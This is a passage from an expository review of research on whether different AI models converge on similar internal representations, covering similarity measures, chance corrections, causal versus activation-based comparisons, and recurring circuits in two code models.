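$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k^{\text{image}}(i)\cap N_k^{\text{text}}(i)|}{k}$$

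where $N_k(i)$ is the set of the $k$ nearest neighbours of item $i$. If a photograph of a lighthouse and its caption share two of their ten neighbours, that pair scores 0.2. The measure works even if the two models have different numbers of dimensions, because it never compares their vectors directly.

Language models that predicted text better had representations more similar to those of vision models. In a separate comparison of 78 vision models, those that did well on many tasks had representations more similar to each other than the weak ones did. Huh and colleagues suggest that few representations are good enough for many tasks at once, that bigger models are more likely to learn them, and that training favours simple solutions.

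They also prove convergence for an idealised world. Certain learners represent two observations $a$ and $b$ as similar to the extent that they occur together more often than chance:

$$K(a,b) = \log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

up to a constant. If lemons and knives appear together four times as often as chance, their similarity is $\log 4$. If every event had exactly one photograph and one caption, the two kinds of data would give the same probabilities, so both learners would arrive at the same similarities. Real photographs have many possible captions, and Huh and colleagues accept that the proof does not strictly cover them.

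The highest agreement score between a language model and a vision model was only about 0.16, where a perfect score is 1. Chance would give about 0.01, so the agreement is real. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 was noise or a major difference between the models.

### Chance baselines and larger collections

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that some similarity measures favour large models for reasons unrelated to how similar their representations are. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities between all pairs of inputs at once, can give a high score to two unrelated representations if they have many dimensions and there are few test inputs. Deeper models are also more likely to score highly by chance, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer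 of the other and report the best score. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers that could match by chance, whereas an 80-layer model and a 40-layer model have 3,200.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling which caption goes with which picture and repeating the whole calculation, including the choice of the best layers. If $\tau$ is the score that only 5% of shuffles exceed, a raw score $s$ becomes

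$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\ 0\right)$$

A raw score of 0.40 with $\tau = 0.25$ would become 0.2.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It lowered the correlation between CKA scores and the language models' ranking by ability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for nearest-neighbour scores stayed near 0.85. More capable language models seemed to be more similar to vision models in which inputs they place close together, but not in how far apart they place them. Gröger and colleagues call this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

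Others dispute the diagnosis. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that correcting the best score over many layers can itself remove the trend, so they consider global convergence an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the measures that kept their trend work at a smaller scale than those that lost it, and also compare a different kind of thing. Either difference could explain why only some measures kept the trend.

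Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, also questioned the nearest-neighbour result, because it came from so few pictures. Among 1,024 pictures, the ten nearest to a car may be the only ones with vehicles in them. Among millions, a vision model can find cars in the same pose, while a language model finds captions about the same make of car. For one pair of models, the score with ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008 when the researchers searched 15 million items. That is still thousands of times the chance level, but the models shared fewer than one neighbour in a hundred. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept scores of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections, so the size of the collection alone did not cause the drop.

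When Koepke and colleagues instead let the number of neighbours grow with the collection, to 1% of its size, agreement between vision and language models stayed steady. The models therefore share broad categories but organise the details differently. On this reading, the "local" agreement that Gröger and colleagues found was also fairly coarse, since ten neighbours are about 1% of a collection of 1,024.

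Researchers also disagree about whether the trend continues in newer models. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models. When they ranked the models by tests of reasoning and knowledge, recent ones aligned less than the trend predicted, though it partly continued on two older measures of language ability. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) finds that the trend continues if the captions are clean and informative. Koepke and colleagues also found that richer captions help, but the gains stopped at 100 to 250 words. Both studies find much less agreement between vision and language models than between models of the same kind.

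Training method also matters, not only scale. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves that separately trained models learn the same representation, apart from a rotation, if their data show the same world and their training pairs link the same states of it. Next-token predictors are not trained this way. A text encoder with 109 million parameters, trained by a more suitable method, aligned with vision better than language models 660 times as large.

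### Similar representations with different causes

Even a perfect similarity score would not satisfy Levy. Suppose two networks each take a number $x$ and have one hidden unit in each of two layers. In both, the first unit computes $h_1 = 2x$. The second unit in network A computes $h_2 = 3h_1$. In network B, the second unit receives $x$ through a connection that skips the first unit, and computes $h_2 = 6x$. Both networks output $h_2$, which equals $6x$ in each.

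| Network | Input | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Output | Output with $h_1$ set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| A | 2 | 4 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

The networks have identical activations on every input, so comparing activations could not distinguish them. But the first unit is a step in A's calculation and has no effect on B's. Hu and colleagues likewise distinguish information that a network represents from information that it uses. Craver would count the first unit as a component of the mechanism only in A.

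*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues on philosophical grounds that some of the reported alignment could be spurious correlation, and that a stronger version of the hypothesis would need to examine what representations do within the whole system.

Some of the older experiments that Huh and colleagues review partly test this. In 2015, Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi joined the early layers of one vision model to the later layers of another, with a simple trained layer in between. If the combined network performs well, the later layers must be able to use what the early ones provide. However, the trained layer may do some of the computation itself, as a flexible map can in causal abstraction. Other researchers later joined text models without a trained layer, so that a decoder trained on French could use the output of an encoder trained on English. This is causal evidence that the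 two models have compatible formats, but each could still process the information with its own algorithm.

### What recurs in two code models

*What, Where, and How* (Wilam, July 2026) divides the question of universality into parts. Wilam compared two code-writing models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, on Python and Rust. He looked for neurons that respond to a construct such as a `for` loop and not just to the word "for". He wrote some prompts that used each keyword in its grammatical role and others that put it elsewhere, such as in a comment. If 100 neurons were active in all the prompts with loops, and 80 of those were also active when "for" appeared in comments, the remaining 20 would give the construct a concept fraction of 0.2.

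The same constructs tended to have high concept fractions in both models, with rank correlations of 0.64 for 58 Python constructs and 0.67 for 57 Rust constructs. Wilam attributes this similarity to the task. The programming language also mattered, since concept fractions in both models were two to three times as high for Rust constructs as for Python constructs.

The models differed in where and how they processed the constructs. For both languages, concept fractions peaked around layers 17 to 19 of 28 in Qwen, but at layers 6 and 7 of 32 in DeepSeek. For a group of simple Python keywords, the number of active neurons jumped in Qwen's early layers, whereas in DeepSeek it stayed low for ten layers and then rose gradually. DeepSeek also reused nearly twice as many neurons as Qwen between equivalent Python and Rust constructs.

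Wilam calls his sets of neurons circuits, but they do not include connections, so they are not circuits in the usual interpretability sense. He tested their causal effects only for Qwen on Python, where ablation clearly supported four constructs, marginally supported two and failed to support a seventh. The agreement between models may also partly result from the keywords, since both models received the same ones and Wilam finds that a construct's concept fraction depends on how ambiguous its keyword is. The study is therefore stronger evidence for a shared ranking of constructs than for a shared mechanism behind any of them. Two models are also too few to determine whether data, architecture or chance caused the differences.

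### Other sources of apparent similarity

Models often share training data. Two language models trained on Wikipedia may share a feature because of Wikipedia, and a model trained on other data may lack it. Levy could still count the feature's causal role as a recurrent pattern, but researchers would have less reason to expect it in the next model. A shared architecture has similar effects. Huh and colleagues add that researchers' choices also make models alike, because researchers often try to build systems that think like people and favour designs that suit the available hardware. Researchers can separate these influences by varying one at a time, for example by training different architectures on the same data.

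The test inputs also affect the result. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming", but notes that a measured representation depends on the inputs as well as the model. If every test picture shows either a dog or an aeroplane, most competent models will separate the pictures into the same two groups.

Circuits can look alike because of how the experimenter aligns them. Uddin, Alam and Pasha (2026), in *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models*, report that circuits in the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama families share 52% to 82% of their structure. This range is unreliable because it doesn't match their own results. In their discussion they give it for modular arithmetic, but their results for that task run from 68% to 82%, and their results over all tasks run from 38% to 82%. Their method also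 leaves out attention heads.

The way Uddin and colleagues match circuits is a further problem. They pair features by how strongly their activations correlate, then count the connections that the matched circuits share. If activations follow a normal distribution, searching 10,000 unrelated features for the best match to a given feature on 100 test inputs should produce a correlation of about 0.4 by chance. They give no chance baseline, so nobody can tell how much of the overlap the matching created. They could estimate this by applying the same procedure to circuits for unrelated tasks, or to models with random weights.

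### Algorithms that outlast their parts

An algorithm is the best candidate for Levy's shared causal structure, if interventions on its steps have matching effects in different models. But whether two models share an algorithm depends heavily on how it is described. In small arithmetic networks, the clock and the pizza count as the same algorithm only if the description leaves out how they combine the two numbers.

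Hu and colleagues cite a 2024 study on stable algorithms by Curt Tigges and colleagues, who examined language models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They followed the circuits for simple tasks, including identifying the indirect object, during training. Different attention heads could take over a step, but the algorithm stayed much the same, and similar algorithms appeared in models of different sizes.

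Some of the change in components could come from the search method, since a head that seems to leave a circuit may only have fallen below the method's cut-off. To confirm that a role has moved from one head to another, researchers would have to ablate both heads before and after the change.

This result supports the flat view. Suppose blocking the heads that steer the model away from the repeated name makes the wrong name more likely in both a small and a large model. Then the same causal structure explains both, even if the heads differ. But the evidence covers only a few simple tasks in related models, and Levy also wants patterns that explain different behaviours.

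Under the mosaic view, researchers still have to explain how each network carries out the algorithm, which means finding the heads in every new model and working out how they encode the repeated name and which others can replace them. The relations between roles do carry over, because name movers need something to steer them in any model, so researchers can use one finished mosaic to decide what to look for in the next. However, a finished mosaic doesn't explain how a role can pass from one head to another during training without the behaviour failing. Perhaps both heads perform the role for a while, as backup heads do after an ablation, but only a detailed study of a particular network could establish that.

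Wilam gives similar advice about code models. A list of constructs from one model is a reasonable starting point for another, but researchers have to locate the relevant layers again. A team that copied its patching experiment from Qwen to DeepSeek without relocating the layers would intervene about twelve layers too late.
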